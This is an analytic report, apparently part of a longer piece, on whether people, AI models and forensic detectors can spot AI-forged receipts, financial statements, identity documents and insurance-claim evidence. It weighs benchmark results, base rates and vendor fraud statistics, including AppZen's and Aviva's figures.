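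A loan reviewer usually has a bundle of documents, which leaves more room for consistency checks. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) reports a small test of such reviewers. The researchers started with 47 genuine PDFs, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms, that 12 banks, employers and other firms had issued to the first author. AI agents then made 134 forged files through native-PDF edits, replacing the holder's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious applicants but leaving every transaction amount, date and balance unchanged. The edits also introduced mismatches, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement, which the researchers knowingly left in.

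Ren and colleagues hired three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. Each reviewed one applicant's files and wrote down a judgement and the reasons for it. The reviewers knew they were taking part in research, but not that anyone had altered the files. Of their 132 judgements, 115 were "Clear", 15 "Suspicious" and two "Insufficient information". The researchers then compared the stated reasons with the original PDFs. Only 14 judgements (10.6%) were based on a real trace of the edit.

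All 14 involved mismatched identifiers. In nine, the reviewers cited account numbers that disagreed within a file; in three, taxpayer numbers that differed between forms; and in two, a letter's account that didn't match the accompanying brokerage statement. None of their visual concerns pointed to an edit. In seven judgements on savings statements, they thought transactions looked cropped or the background was inconsistent, but the genuine statements looked the same. They were also suspicious of a large transfer, an empty account and some tax amounts under a dollar, all of which were in the originals.

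The reviewers rarely compared one document with another, or at least rarely reported what they found. They raised a valid concern about nine of the 23 files with an internal mismatch, but only five of the 78 whose mismatch was visible only by comparison with another file. Nobody raised a valid concern about the 31 files without a mismatch, though most of these were credit-card statements and the type of document may have affected the result. Software could compare numbers across a bundle more consistently than a person, but it would also produce false alarms, since honest applicants can have several accounts and issuers mask numbers in different ways. Ren and colleagues didn't measure how often those false alarms would occur.

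Three reviewers are too few to represent a profession, and each saw a different bundle, so the results can't separate their skill from the difficulty of the files. The test included no genuine files, so it also can't show how often the reviewers would have refused an honest applicant. The retained mismatches probably made the forgeries easier to catch. But the forgers didn't change the amounts, so they didn't have to make the tax, deductions and running totals agree, as someone inflating a salary would.

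The 10.6% also depends on choices by the researchers and reviewers. One reviewer reported a labelling mistake and submitted a corrected file, which changed 18 "Suspicious" judgements to "Clear". The first author alone decided which concerns matched an edit. The researchers have ties to Scam.ai, which develops document-fraud detection products, so they have an interest in showing that human review is unreliable. The reviewers received $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, or roughly one to four minutes a file. They may have worked less carefully than they would on a loan they were responsible for.

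There seem to be no comparable recent tests of accounts staff or of examiners who check identity documents. For portraits, the nearest evidence comes from the public. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 web users to sort sets of 20 images, drawn from a deliberately difficult collection, into real and AI-generated. They averaged 54% accuracy, took about seven seconds per image and improved little over repeated attempts. A passport officer can take longer, so the result applies more to a letting agent glancing at a scan.

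### What a warning and an artificial base rate do to the results

A person who expects half the images to be forged will reject more of them than someone who has just approved 300 genuine receipts. A common statistical model makes it possible to estimate the effect. It assumes that each image arouses some level of suspicion, that forgeries arouse more on average, and that the viewer rejects anything above a threshold. The distance between the average suspicion for forged and genuine images, d′, is

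d′ = z(share of forgeries caught) − z(share of genuine items rejected)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For receipts in the Montreal experiment, this is z(0.709) − z(0.513), or about 0.52.

If an employer's staff had the same ability but raised their threshold until they rejected only 5% of genuine receipts, they would catch about 13% of forged ones, down from 71%. If 1% of all receipts were forged, only about 2.6% of the receipts they flagged would be forgeries. An honest traveller with ten receipts would still have a 40% chance of at least one query, assuming each receipt carried the same independent risk. Lowering the threshold would catch more forgeries but bother most honest staff, so no threshold makes a glance work well.

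The loan reviewers, who had no warning, called 87% of the forged files clear, as the model would predict for unsuspecting people. However, their documents and the method of forgery were too different for a direct comparison with the Montreal participants.

Asking for more proof when staff are unsure about a document may not be enough to stop forgeries. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants who looked at everyday scenes caught 58% of the AI-generated images, and 70% of these participants said they would lean towards "AI-generated" when they couldn't decide. Participants who looked at more sensitive scenes caught only 40%, although 89% said they would lean that way. Presumably, many of the images they missed didn't leave them undecided. In the Montreal experiment, participants chose "unsure" for only 5.4% of images, and 64% of those images were genuine.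 Asking for more proof in such cases would be kinder to honest claimants than refusing them, but it would catch few forgeries.

Experiments on single images also leave out most of what an organisation knows about a claim. Participants in Montreal had no diary, case file or claims history, so their results apply only to checks of a document's appearance.

The numbers will also date quickly, because both the generators and the viewers change. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) treats detection as something that changes over time, since people may learn new cues as they see more AI images. Its images date from July 2025 and its participants' answers from late 2025 and early 2026. Tan and colleagues expect newer generators to change the exact figures in their study within weeks. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the finding that people are more suspicious of genuine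 receipts than of other genuine photos, should last longer.

Ren and colleagues recommend a larger test that mixes genuine and forged files and records when reviewers ask the issuer for confirmation. An employer or insurer could run a version of this by adding known forgeries to its staff's normal queue without telling them which ones. This would measure how well staff perform at close to the real rate of forgery, with their usual time pressure and records. If they caught none of 30 planted forgeries, their true catch rate would probably be below 10%.

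## Tests of software that detects forged documents

Software can examine every pixel of a receipt and add up its figures in a moment, so it might catch forgeries that people miss. It looks for traces that forging leaves in the pixels or the file, which is a more detailed version of an appearance check. It also looks for contradictions in the document's content, which is a consistency check.

### Traces in the image and errors in the figures

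A camera sensor adds a faint pattern of noise to every photo, and JPEG compresses the picture in small blocks. Pasting in a digit from another image usually disturbs both patterns. TruFor, a 2023 research detector that many studies use for comparison, checks for breaks in the noise and gives each image a map of suspicious areas and an overall score. DocTamper, also from 2023, is for documents and checks for disturbed compression and characters that don't match their neighbours.

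Generative models leave fewer of these traces. *AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that inpainting creates new pixels to suit their surroundings, so there is no pasted edge or duplicated patch to find. Apart from any watermark the generator adds, only a faint statistical pattern remains, and it varies from one generator to another. A detector may therefore miss forgeries made with generators it wasn't trained on.

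A file's metadata can also reveal a forgery. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* reports that sample images from VerifTools, an underground seller of fake IDs, carried metadata from ordinary image-editing software. But many genuine files lose their metadata when sent through a messaging app, so missing metadata isn't suspicious.

Software reads a document's text and checks it for contradictions. Suppose a receipt for the Leeds dinner lists two main courses at £19.50 each, a starter at £9.50, wine at £24.00 and a dessert at £7.50, with a total of £84.00 including £12.60 of VAT. The items add up to £80.00. VAT should be one sixth of the total, which is £14.00 on £84.00 or £13.33 on £80.00, and £12.60 matches neither. A £4.00 tip could explain the total but not the VAT.

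Image models make arithmetic errors on receipts because they draw digits as shapes that tend to appear there, without calculating anything. Some genuine receipts also seem to fail the arithmetic test, for example if they include a discount or untaxed food, or if the software misreads a digit.

Checking a document's arithmetic is less useful when the forger has the right figures before the model draws them, because the model then only has to copy them. It doesn't help when an edit changes only a date, a name or an address, because the sums are unchanged.

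### Synthetic receipts with wrong sums

In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested five general-purpose AI models on 935 fully synthetic receipts and 300 genuine ones from two public collections. OpenAI's models generated the text and images of the synthetic receipts, which covered 159 categories of shop, restaurant and filling station. The five models judged all 1,235 images, answering questions about each receipt's appearance, its sums, tax and rounding, and whether its address, items and date were plausible.

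Thirty people also rated the appearance of about 100 receipts each, from 1 (clearly artificial) to 5 (indistinguishable from real). They gave genuine receipts 4.47 on average and synthetic ones 2.60, a larger gap than any of the models produced. Nobody asked them whether a receipt was genuine. Zhang and colleagues instead decided in advance to count any average score of 3 or below as a verdict of "synthetic". Under that rule, people caught 77.0% of the forgeries and wrongly rejected 12.0% of the genuine receipts. Counting a score of 4 as "synthetic" too would have raised these figures to 93.1% and 30.7%.

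The table shows the results. Its last column applies each judge's error rates to an employer where 1% of receipts are forged. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of forgeries caught with the share of flagged documents that are forged.

| Judge | Forgeries caught | Genuine receipts rejected | F1 | Flags that are right at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 0.975 | 12% |
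| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 0.890 | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.873 | 1.1% |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% | 0.852 | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 0.685 | 8.6% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.204 | 6.3% |

(The paper's name for the best model may be wrong, since the identifier given for it belongs to the later Claude Sonnet 4.6.)

F1 is a poor guide for an employer here. About three quarters of the images were forgeries, so a program that called every receipt forged would have scored 0.862. Grok 4 scored only slightly higher, and it rejected nine in ten genuine receipts. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower F1 than Claude but rejects fewer genuine receipts. If 1% of receipts were forged, its flags would be right about twice as often as Claude's, though about three in four would still be wrong.

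The models seem to succeed mostly by checking arithmetic. Claude flagged 97.2% of the synthetic receipts for items that didn't add up, and Gemini flagged 85.9%. Zhang and colleagues say the flagged errors match real ones in the images, but a model already inclined to label a receipt fake may also flag errors that aren't there.

Zhang and colleagues then estimated how the models would do if forgers got the sums right. They credited a model with catching a forgery only if it had also given the receipt a low score for appearance or found a factual fault such as an implausible address. Claude's F1 fell only from 0.975 to 0.918 and Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840, while GPT-5 Nano's fell from 0.685 to 0.518. These estimates are probably too optimistic. The models had already seen the wrong sums, which may have led them to judge everything else more harshly. Some of the factual faults were also crude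 and easy for a forger to avoid, such as shops in "Anytown, USA".

A difference in file formats makes all these results harder to trust. Every synthetic receipt was a PNG, which keeps pixels exactly, and every genuine one was a JPEG, which leaves small compression marks. A model could have separated the two groups partly by those marks, which have nothing to do with forgery. The marks would not help an employer who receives receipts in both formats, and the software might flag genuine PNG screenshots as suspicious.

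People did much better with genuine receipts in Zhang and colleagues' study than in the Montreal experiment, where participants rejected 51.3% of them. The two studies used different collections of receipts, and the Montreal participants had to decide whether each receipt was real or synthetic, while Zhang and colleagues' annotators only rated appearance. A false reject rate for receipts therefore depends heavily on which genuine receipts the researchers chose and what they asked people to do.

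### Forgeries that change one field

Wu and colleagues tested inpainting by using two commercial AI tools, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Ideogram v2 Edit, to change one field containing a number in each of 4,061 pictures of receipts and forms from public collections. Each edit cost roughly a cent and typically covered 0.92% of the image. They then ran three detectors, without adapting them, on 812 of the forgeries and the 812 genuine originals.

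| Detector | AUC in an earlier test | AUC on AI-edited documents |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.96 | 0.751 |
| DocTamper | 0.98 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4o, asked whether a number had been altered | none | 0.509 |

AI editing may not account for the whole drop, because the earlier figures come from the developers' own tests, which used different images. TruFor's 0.96 comes from a test on ordinary photographs, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the move to documents probably explains part of its decline. DocTamper's developers built it for documents, so a switch from photographs can't be the main reason it fell to near chance.

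Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, a detector that rejects 5% of genuine documents would catch about 80% of forgeries at an AUC of 0.96, but only 25% at 0.751 and 8% at 0.563.

Wu and colleagues' results also varied by editing tool. TruFor's AUC was 0.778 for edits by Gemini and 0.521 for those by Ideogram, though the test included only 85 Ideogram images. Its map of suspicious areas did better than its overall score, with an AUC of 0.916 for distinguishing altered pixels from genuine ones. TruFor therefore often detects signs of editing in the right place but loses them when it condenses a whole page into one number.

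Small edits are probably hard to detect partly because most of the picture is real. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), a study of 30,000 photos and their inpainted versions, argues that detectors rely on patterns spread across the whole image. In AIForge-Doc, everything outside the edited field is unchanged from the original.

Checking the arithmetic wouldn't have caught many of these forgeries either. At least a third of the edits changed a phone number or a number in a shop's address, which has no effect on a receipt's sums. Wu and colleagues chose what to forge from the fields the public collections had labelled, so the benchmark is a weaker test of detecting altered totals than its subject suggests. About a quarter of the images came from a collection of Indonesian receipts, in which most of the edits did change prices or totals. Checking the sums on those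 receipts might have worked better than all three detectors, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

Image generators improved quickly during this research. Wu and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 for the first version of the benchmark and found none of its edits good enough to use. By April 2026 the same group had released AIForge-Doc v2, with 3,066 edits by the newer GPT-Image-2. TruFor's AUC on these edits was 0.599 and DocTamper's was 0.585. An AUC of 0.599 corresponds to catching about 10% of forgeries at a 5% false reject rate.

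ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports that people judged the documents correctly 50.1% of the time, the same as guessing. GPT-Image-2 was hardly better at detecting its own forgeries, with an AUC of 0.532. It classified nearly 85% of them as genuine, and more detailed instructions made it less accurate by leading it into false reasoning.

GPT4o-Receipt and both versions of AIForge-Doc have authors at Scam.ai, a detection company that benefits when free detectors do badly. But the low scores they report agree with results from elsewhere, including a large benchmark by researchers at Baidu and several Chinese universities.

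### Photographed documents and digital ones

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, first tested whether AI-generated documents are harder to detect than other AI-generated pictures. They took 545 photos of documents and 545 everyday photos, regenerated both sets with the same AI models, and saved all the generated images as JPEGs so that detectors couldn't identify them by file format. They set each of six detectors to reject 5% of genuine images. One of the best, DDA, caught 72.7% of the regenerated everyday photos but only 59.4% of the documents. Another, B-Free, caught 65.3% of the everyday photos and 51.5% of the documents.

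Much of the difference arises because many detectors examine only a square from the middle of an image, and in a document that square may contain little printing. Fu and colleagues found that the traces of AI generation cluster around text. DDA caught 44.6% of the synthetic images when it examined areas without text and 63.1% when it examined areas dense with it.

Fu and colleagues' main benchmark, AIGDoc, has about 27,000 synthetic images from 13 generators. They include fully synthetic documents, edited photographs of documents, and edited images of digital documents such as electronic invoices. Fu and colleagues tested nine existing detectors and three versions of their own. Half the images in each test were genuine, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of two of the existing detectors, including PROBE, the best on average, and of the version that they trained on documents.

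| Type of forgery and generator | PROBE | Effort | Trained on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full synthesis, Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | 99.5% | 58.2% | 95.7% |
| Full synthesis, GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 51.2% | 74.2% | 83.9% |
| Edited photo, Seedream 5.0-Lite | 98.9% | 48.3% | 98.1% |
| Edited photo, Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 50.4% | 54.9% | 60.6% |
| Edited digital document, Qwen-Image-Edit (Alibaba) | 39.1% | 50.1% | 65.6% |
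| Edited digital document, Nano Banana 2 | 36.1% | 24.5% | 50.0% |

PROBE is almost always right on images from one company's generators but does no better than guessing on another's. An insurer that tested it only on Seedream images would wrongly think it was reliable. Training on documents helped a great deal, even though Fu and colleagues used images from a much older model and none from the generators in the table. But an accuracy of 83.9% is still too low for routine use. If 1% of documents are forged and the detector is equally accurate on genuine and forged ones, only about 5% of the documents it flags would be forged.

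The detectors did worst on digital documents, and scores below 50% mean they rejected genuine documents, which would hurt honest claimants. DDA was right on 23.9% of the images in the Qwen-Image-Edit test, so it must have rejected at least 52% of the genuine documents, even if it missed every forgery. SICA, a detector meant to cover everything from deepfakes to forged documents, was right on 8.3%, so it rejected at least 83% of the genuine documents. This is probably because developers train most detectors on camera photos, and a clean digital invoice has no camera noise.

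None of these benchmarks includes edits to native PDFs, which may leave no trace in the pixels. Software that looks for such traces is therefore poorly suited to checking emailed receipts, bills and payslips. To catch these edits, software has to examine the file's structure or compare its contents with other documents.

### Why a threshold does not transfer

A detector gives each image a score, and someone has to choose the score above which the organisation acts. Most research code uses 0.5. In *DocForge-Bench*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 14 published detectors, without adapting them, on eight collections of altered text, receipts and mock identity cards. Many of the detectors ranked forged pixels above genuine ones reasonably well, with AUCs of 0.76 or more, but at a threshold of 0.5 they marked almost none of the forged area correctly.

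Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to the size of the edits. In the photo collections that developers of general detectors normally use, the altered area covers 10–30% of the picture. In the eight document collections it covered 0.27–4.17%, so scores for forged areas rarely reached the 0.5 threshold. Choosing a new threshold with only ten images from the same collection recovered 39–55% of the gap between the usual result and the best possible one in the cases they tested. The best possible result assumes an ideal threshold for each image, which nobody could know in advance.

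Fu and colleagues found the same problem within single documents. To reject no more than 5% of genuine images, B-Free needed a threshold of 0.779 on areas without text but 0.214 on areas full of text. At 0.5, it would reject too many genuine areas without text and miss many forgeries in dense text. This also explains why their results seem to contradict an earlier benchmark, TextFake, which reported that detectors get worse as text gets denser. Fu and colleagues saw a similar decline for several detectors at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but the trend reversed for most detectors once they adjusted the threshold for each density.

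An employer that uses the same threshold for till receipts and hotel invoices could therefore get far more false rejects on one than the other. To set separate thresholds, it would need genuine and forged examples of each type, and new forgeries whenever a new generator appears. Large firms might manage this, but a landlord with four applicants a year couldn't.

DocForge-Bench is a limited guide to AI forgery because most of its forgeries come from conventional editing, although its identity cards include AI face swaps and replaced text. Zhao and colleagues also left genuine documents out of the scores, so they don't report how often the detectors mistake them for forgeries. Several of these researchers, like the AIForge-Doc group, work at Scam.ai.

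### Whether identity documents are still harder to fake

Identity documents have physical details that receipts lack, and image models may not be able to copy them. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, published in January 2026, tested a range of models, including FLUX.2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, on tasks such as replacing a portrait or adding text. The results looked plausible at a glance, but the models had smoothed out security patterns and garbled microscopic lettering, and their portraits looked like digital photos rather than laser engravings. The models also changed parts of the document that they should have left alone.

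The paper gives one specialist's opinion of selected examples and doesn't measure how many forgeries a bank's software or staff would have caught. Some of its observations are already out of date. It listed unreadable text and mismatched fonts among the main faults, but by April GPT-Image-2 was editing text well enough that people couldn't pick out the changes. The findings on printing and engraving may have held up better, though there seem to be no newer tests of the same details.

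Those details help only if the checker can see them, and the paper warns that they fade with blur, compression, low resolution or poor light. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* compares what different capture methods preserve. A flatbed scanner at 300 to 1,200 dots per inch can record microprinting. A phone photo can show signs that someone photographed a screen, but often loses fine print to blur, uneven light and compression. Video can also show whether a hologram changes as the document tilts, so the January paper suggests asking for a short clip.

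The survey also includes an experiment that resembles a remote identity check. The researchers used generative editing to put new faces and details into ID card layouts, printed 140 cards on plastic and photographed each with four devices, which gave 560 forged images. They then ran nine publicly available models on these and on 136 images of genuine documents. None of the models had been trained on the forgeries.

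At its ordinary setting, GPT-5 accepted 37.1% of the forgeries and rejected 5.9% of the genuine documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 24.3% and rejected 17.6%. At settings strict enough to accept only 1% of forgeries, every model rejected more than 70% of genuine documents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all of them.

None of the nine models met the US federal standard, which caps false accepts and false rejects at 10% each. With false accepts held at 10%, GPT-5 had the lowest false reject rate, 26.5%. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 560 images of 140 different cards. There is also no information on whether the forgeries had convincing microprinting. If they didn't, as the January paper would suggest, the software still missed many of them in photos.

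An appearance check on a photo of an ID therefore looks much weaker than the same check on the card itself. This supports the prediction that checks on emailed pictures of identity documents will fail well before checks that use the passport chip or the issuer's record. It also suggests that live capture adds less protection than it seems to if the forger has printed a card.

### Why the results disagree, and what a buyer can test

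Claude's F1 of 0.975 on synthetic receipts and GPT-4o's AUC of 0.509 on edited ones are hard to compare because the tests differed in almost every way. Claude judged receipts that contained many wrong sums, and its prompt told it to check them. GPT-4o saw genuine documents with one number changed, often a phone number, and had to say whether anything looked altered. Detailed instructions probably help when a document contains a contradiction, but otherwise they may lead a model to invent reasons, as seems to have happened with GPT-Image-2.

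TruFor and DocTamper date from 2023, so their poor results against GPT-Image-2 don't show that no software can detect its work. The GuangJian Team's *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports a detector that stays accurate on images from GPT-Image-2. Qu's *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* (2026) argues that earlier collections of forgeries were too narrow to train a robust detector and introduces a much larger and more varied one. Both papers report on their developers' own systems. Newer detectors may well catch up with today's generators, but an organisation would have to keep replacing them as new generators appear.

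The most independent tests so far are competitions. Korshunov (2025) describes the DeepID challenge, in which teams submitted software that detects altered identity documents. The organisers ran every entry on their own machine, cut off from the internet, and based 70% of the final score on a private collection that the teams had never seen. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* reports that this collection held 20,000 real identity documents. In the same study, researchers ran the published version of one entry, Sunlight, on their own photos of printed cards. It accepted 25.0% of the forgeries and rejected 61.8% of the genuine documents. The competition had focused on digital edits, so even a detector from a well-run test can fail on another kind of forgery.

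There seem to be no published independent tests of the commercial detectors that employers, insurers and landlords can buy. These products could be better than the research software, because companies that sell identity checks see far more genuine documents than a university can. According to the survey, models trained on large private collections from industry clearly beat those trained on public data in other competitions for detecting fake ID cards.

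A buyer can ask for the false reject rate on its own kinds of documents, which matters more than a headline accuracy figure. If 1% of an employer's receipts are forged and the software catches 80% of them, it can reject no more than 0.8% of genuine receipts for at least half its flags to be right. That is about a third of the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash in Zhang and colleagues' test. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, the employer would need to test about 375 receipts it knows to be genuine and have none rejected. It would also need recent forgeries of several types to measure how many the software catches, since a vendor's 80% might come from tests on fully synthetic documents made by last year's generators.

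## Fraud records and cases: receipts, insurance claims and refunds

Employers, insurers and shops keep records of the false documents they catch. Unlike the experiments, these records show what forgers submit when they are trying to get money. But they leave out every forgery that passed, and companies that sell detection software publish many of the best-known figures.

### The receipts AppZen caught

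AppZen, which sells detection software, reported that AI-made receipts were 14% of the fakes it flagged in September 2025. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) gives the company's figures as 0% for March 2025 and 70.8% by mid-May 2026. The 70.8%, like the 14%, is a share of detected fraud, not of all receipts, as Corbeels (2026) points out in *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls*. Over the whole period, AppZen caught 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, for claims totaling $148,143.

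That is about $101 per receipt, two receipts per employee and $850 per company over 14 months. The median receipt was $32, according to *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Drive Most Expense Fraud* (Thrift, 2026), an article for a company that sells accounting software. A few large claims pull up the average, including $12,900 from one telecoms employee who submitted 11 receipts.

One of the ten largest US companies accounted for 340 of the receipts, submitted by 142 employees in 22 countries. According to Treasury News Network, AppZen reported a repeat-offender rate of 41% at what is probably the same company. If a repeat offender is someone who submitted more than one AI-made receipt, 58 employees submitted about 256 of the 340, an average of more than four each.

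These numbers are tiny for a large employer. If 50,000 of the company's staff each submitted ten receipts a month, that would be 7 million receipts over 14 months, and the 340 would be about one in 20,000. Even if AppZen missed nine forgeries for every one it caught, only one receipt in 2,000 would be an AI forgery. That is far below the 2.2% at which checking every $100 receipt would pay for itself, so on these assumptions checking a random sample makes more sense.

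Low totals don't mean the check works. At a European optical retailer, one employee submitted 45 fake receipts in 15 expense reports before anyone noticed a pattern. If reviewers had a 10% chance of catching each receipt, independently of the others, fewer than one such employee in 100 would have got all 45 past them. AppZen presumably chose to report this case because it was extreme, but it suggests that at least some reviewers catch almost no fakes when they check small receipts one at a time.

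### What the series leaves out

AppZen's software first looks for unusual spending, such as a purchase at an odd time of day or one that doesn't suit the employee's job, then checks only the flagged receipts for signs that a chatbot made them, according to The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it’s AI vs AI* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article. A forged receipt for an ordinary lunch on an ordinary working day may therefore never reach the second stage. That stage also looks for repetition, such as the same waiter's name on several receipts, so it is probably better at catching habitual forgers than people who forge one receipt, which would make repeat offenders seem more common than they are.

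The starting figure of 0% may also be too low. AppZen began building a tool to detect chatbot-made receipts only after ChatGPT started producing realistic images in spring 2025. Few people can have submitted such receipts before then, but AppZen would have struggled to recognise any that they did. Some of the later rise may come from better detection.

The figures for September 2025 differ. The Star's article, published early that month, put AI's share at about 30% of the fraudulent receipts AppZen caught. Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts* gives the 14% as a share of all fraudulent documents, which may include invoices and other paperwork. That would explain the lower share, but AppZen doesn't seem to have reconciled the two figures. The rise by May 2026 is large from either one.

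Other reports change what the percentage refers to. Notebookcheck's *AI fraud* says around 14% of all receipts AppZen reviewed were AI fakes, which would mean one business expense in seven was forged. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) has a headline that is closer but still too broad, because not all expense fraud involves a fake receipt.

Some employees use AI only to recreate a genuine receipt they lost, according to AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts*. AppZen's chief executive told the New York Times that a first fake often covers a legitimate expense, and that people who aren't caught then do it again.

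### How common AI-made receipts are

AppZen says only that fakes are a very small share of all receipts, but two other expense-software companies gave figures to the New York Times. Expensify said it detects hundreds of AI-made receipts a month among the millions it processes, which is less than 0.1%. SAP Concur said its auditing tool, Verify, had flagged about 1% of receipts as potentially AI-generated.

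The difference is at least tenfold, and false alarms could explain much of it. Verify would produce SAP Concur's figure without a single forgery if it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine receipts. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected 2.3% of genuine receipts. Expensify's count could instead be too low, because it includes only what its software detected. Both companies sell expense software with detection features.

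The same articles often mention that Ramp, a financial-technology company, flagged more than $1 million in invoice fraud within 90 days. That figure does not cover employees' receipts. Fox Business reports that the threats Ramp described included fake vendors and changed bank details, so some of the $1 million may not have involved AI-made documents.

Investigators' records show no clear jump in expense fraud so far. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found inflated or invented expenses in about 13% of cases in its 2024 study, with a median loss of $50,000. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026*, described at the start, the share was the same and the median loss fell to $36,000. The association's research director told the New York Times that members blame AI for an increase in expense fraud, which the studies might not show yet. Members report only the largest case they have recently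 investigated, which would rarely be a series of false claims for $32 lunches. Frauds also typically take 18 months to detect, so many recent ones would be missing from the studies.

Thrift cites an unnamed study that put total exposure to expense and travel fraud at $3.5 billion, of which about $175 million, or 5%, involved AI-generated documents. An estimate without a named source deserves little weight, but AI-generated documents could account for both 5% of losses and 70.8% of flagged fake receipts, because many of the costliest schemes need no forged receipt.

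### Whether AI added fraud or replaced template sites

Fake receipts were common before chatbots could generate them. AppZen counted over 3.5 million made on the four leading template websites in six months. Most of these probably never reached an employer that uses AppZen, and some may not have been meant for expense claims. Still, the total is about 19,000 a day, which supports the objection that templates had already made forgery easy.

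Templates made up 95–100% of the fakes AppZen flagged in spring 2025 and 29% in May 2026. AI overtook them in April 2026. AppZen told the New York Times in September 2025 that the number of fakes it caught had grown by about 30% since May 2024, which suggests people did not simply swap one tool for another. The second row below sets the May 2024 number at 100 and uses the company's 30% figure for AI's share. The last two rows show what AI's 70.8% share in May 2026 could mean under different assumptions.

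| | Template and other fakes | AI-made fakes | All fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| September 2025, AI share 30% | 91 | 39 | 130 |
| May 2026, if the total stayed at 130 | 38 | 92 | 130 |
| May 2026, if other fakes stayed at 91 | 91 | 221 | 312 |

By September 2025, most AI-made fakes seem to have added to other fakes rather than replaced them, since other fakes had fallen by only 9. If AI's share were 14%, other fakes would have risen to 112, and AI would have replaced none of them. But AppZen may also have gained customers or improved its software in those 16 months, either of which would raise the number caught without any increase in fraud.

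The figures for May 2026 could mean that AI has replaced more than half of the template fakes, or that the number of fakes has more than doubled since September. AppZen could settle this by publishing fakes per 1,000 receipts for the same group of customers over time.

The size of the claims suggests that forgers have changed their behaviour as well as their tools. Template fakes averaged $182, against about $101 for AI-made ones. AppZen's co-founder thinks employees have moved from submitting one fake large enough to justify the risk to submitting many tiny ones. If those averages held in May 2026, AI-made receipts were 70.8% of the fakes by number but only about 57% by value. The forger's formula predicts smaller claims when forging takes less work, because a $32 receipt isn't worth an hour's work but may be worth a minute's.

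The two categories also overlap. A forensic accountant interviewed in Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* describes people combining template websites with AI editing. A receipt made that way could fall into either category, depending on which trace the software finds first.

### Aviva's £233 million

Insurers' records contain less about AI fraud than headlines suggest. Aviva, a large British insurer, detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, a record for the company, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026). Aviva also said that more claimants, especially drivers, were submitting AI-made pictures or doctored paperwork, but did not say how many.

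The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026) attributes the full £233 million to fraudsters' use of AI tools, but that figure covers all the suspect claims Aviva detected, whether or not they involved AI.

The record total of £233 million partly reflects a bigger company, since Aviva bought Direct Line, another insurer, in July 2025 (Aviva, 2026). Most of Aviva's more detailed figures exclude Direct Line's brands, including those showing that motor insurance made up more than seven in ten bogus claims and that the value of detected motor fraud rose by 39%. Multiplying £233 million by 70% to estimate motor fraud would therefore mix two different groups of customers.

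A 39% rise in value can also happen without more fraud if each claim becomes more expensive or the insurer investigates more closely. Insurance Times attributes the rise to Aviva finding more high-value attempts to inflate claims. Insurance Times also reports 105,000 fraudulent insurance applications, which Aviva counts separately because they involve people buying cover rather than claiming on it.

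The average suspect claim was worth about £12,700, far more than a claim for a small dent or broken windscreen that an insurer might settle from a photo. Aviva's investigators probably concentrate on expensive claims, such as those for injuries and replacement cars. Aviva's total is therefore a poor measure of fraud in small photo claims, where checks should fail early based on the cost comparison. An insurer that automatically pays a £400 claim has no reason to record it as suspect.

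Aviva doesn't seem to publish the number of claims it examined, so outsiders can't work out a fraud rate. The nearest figure is the £31.9 billion in claims and benefits that Aviva (2025) says it paid in 2025. The detected fraud equals about 0.7% of that total, but the total includes other kinds of business, such as life insurance, so the rate for general insurance claims must be higher. Some of the 18,400 suspect claimants may also have been honest.

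Other figures on altered photos are even harder to interpret. Hever (2026), in *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud*, mentions a 300% increase in doctored claim photos in a year at one major UK insurer, but doesn't name the insurer or give the starting number, so the increase could be from 10 photos to 40 or from 1,000 to 4,000. Hever runs UVeye, which sells vehicle-inspection systems. In *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat*, the software company SAS, which sells detection software, describes an insurer that asked for help with a "surge" in fraudulent receipt images, but also gives no number.

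### Exaggerated damage and invented accidents

AI can help a claimant exaggerate real damage or invent an event. SAS made examples of both, including an entirely synthetic street collision and a real coffee table with a fake crack. In Insurance Business' *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud*, Aviva's investigators report fabricated accident scenes in motor claims and say home insurance customers often inflate the damage, repair costs or value of belongings in otherwise genuine claims.

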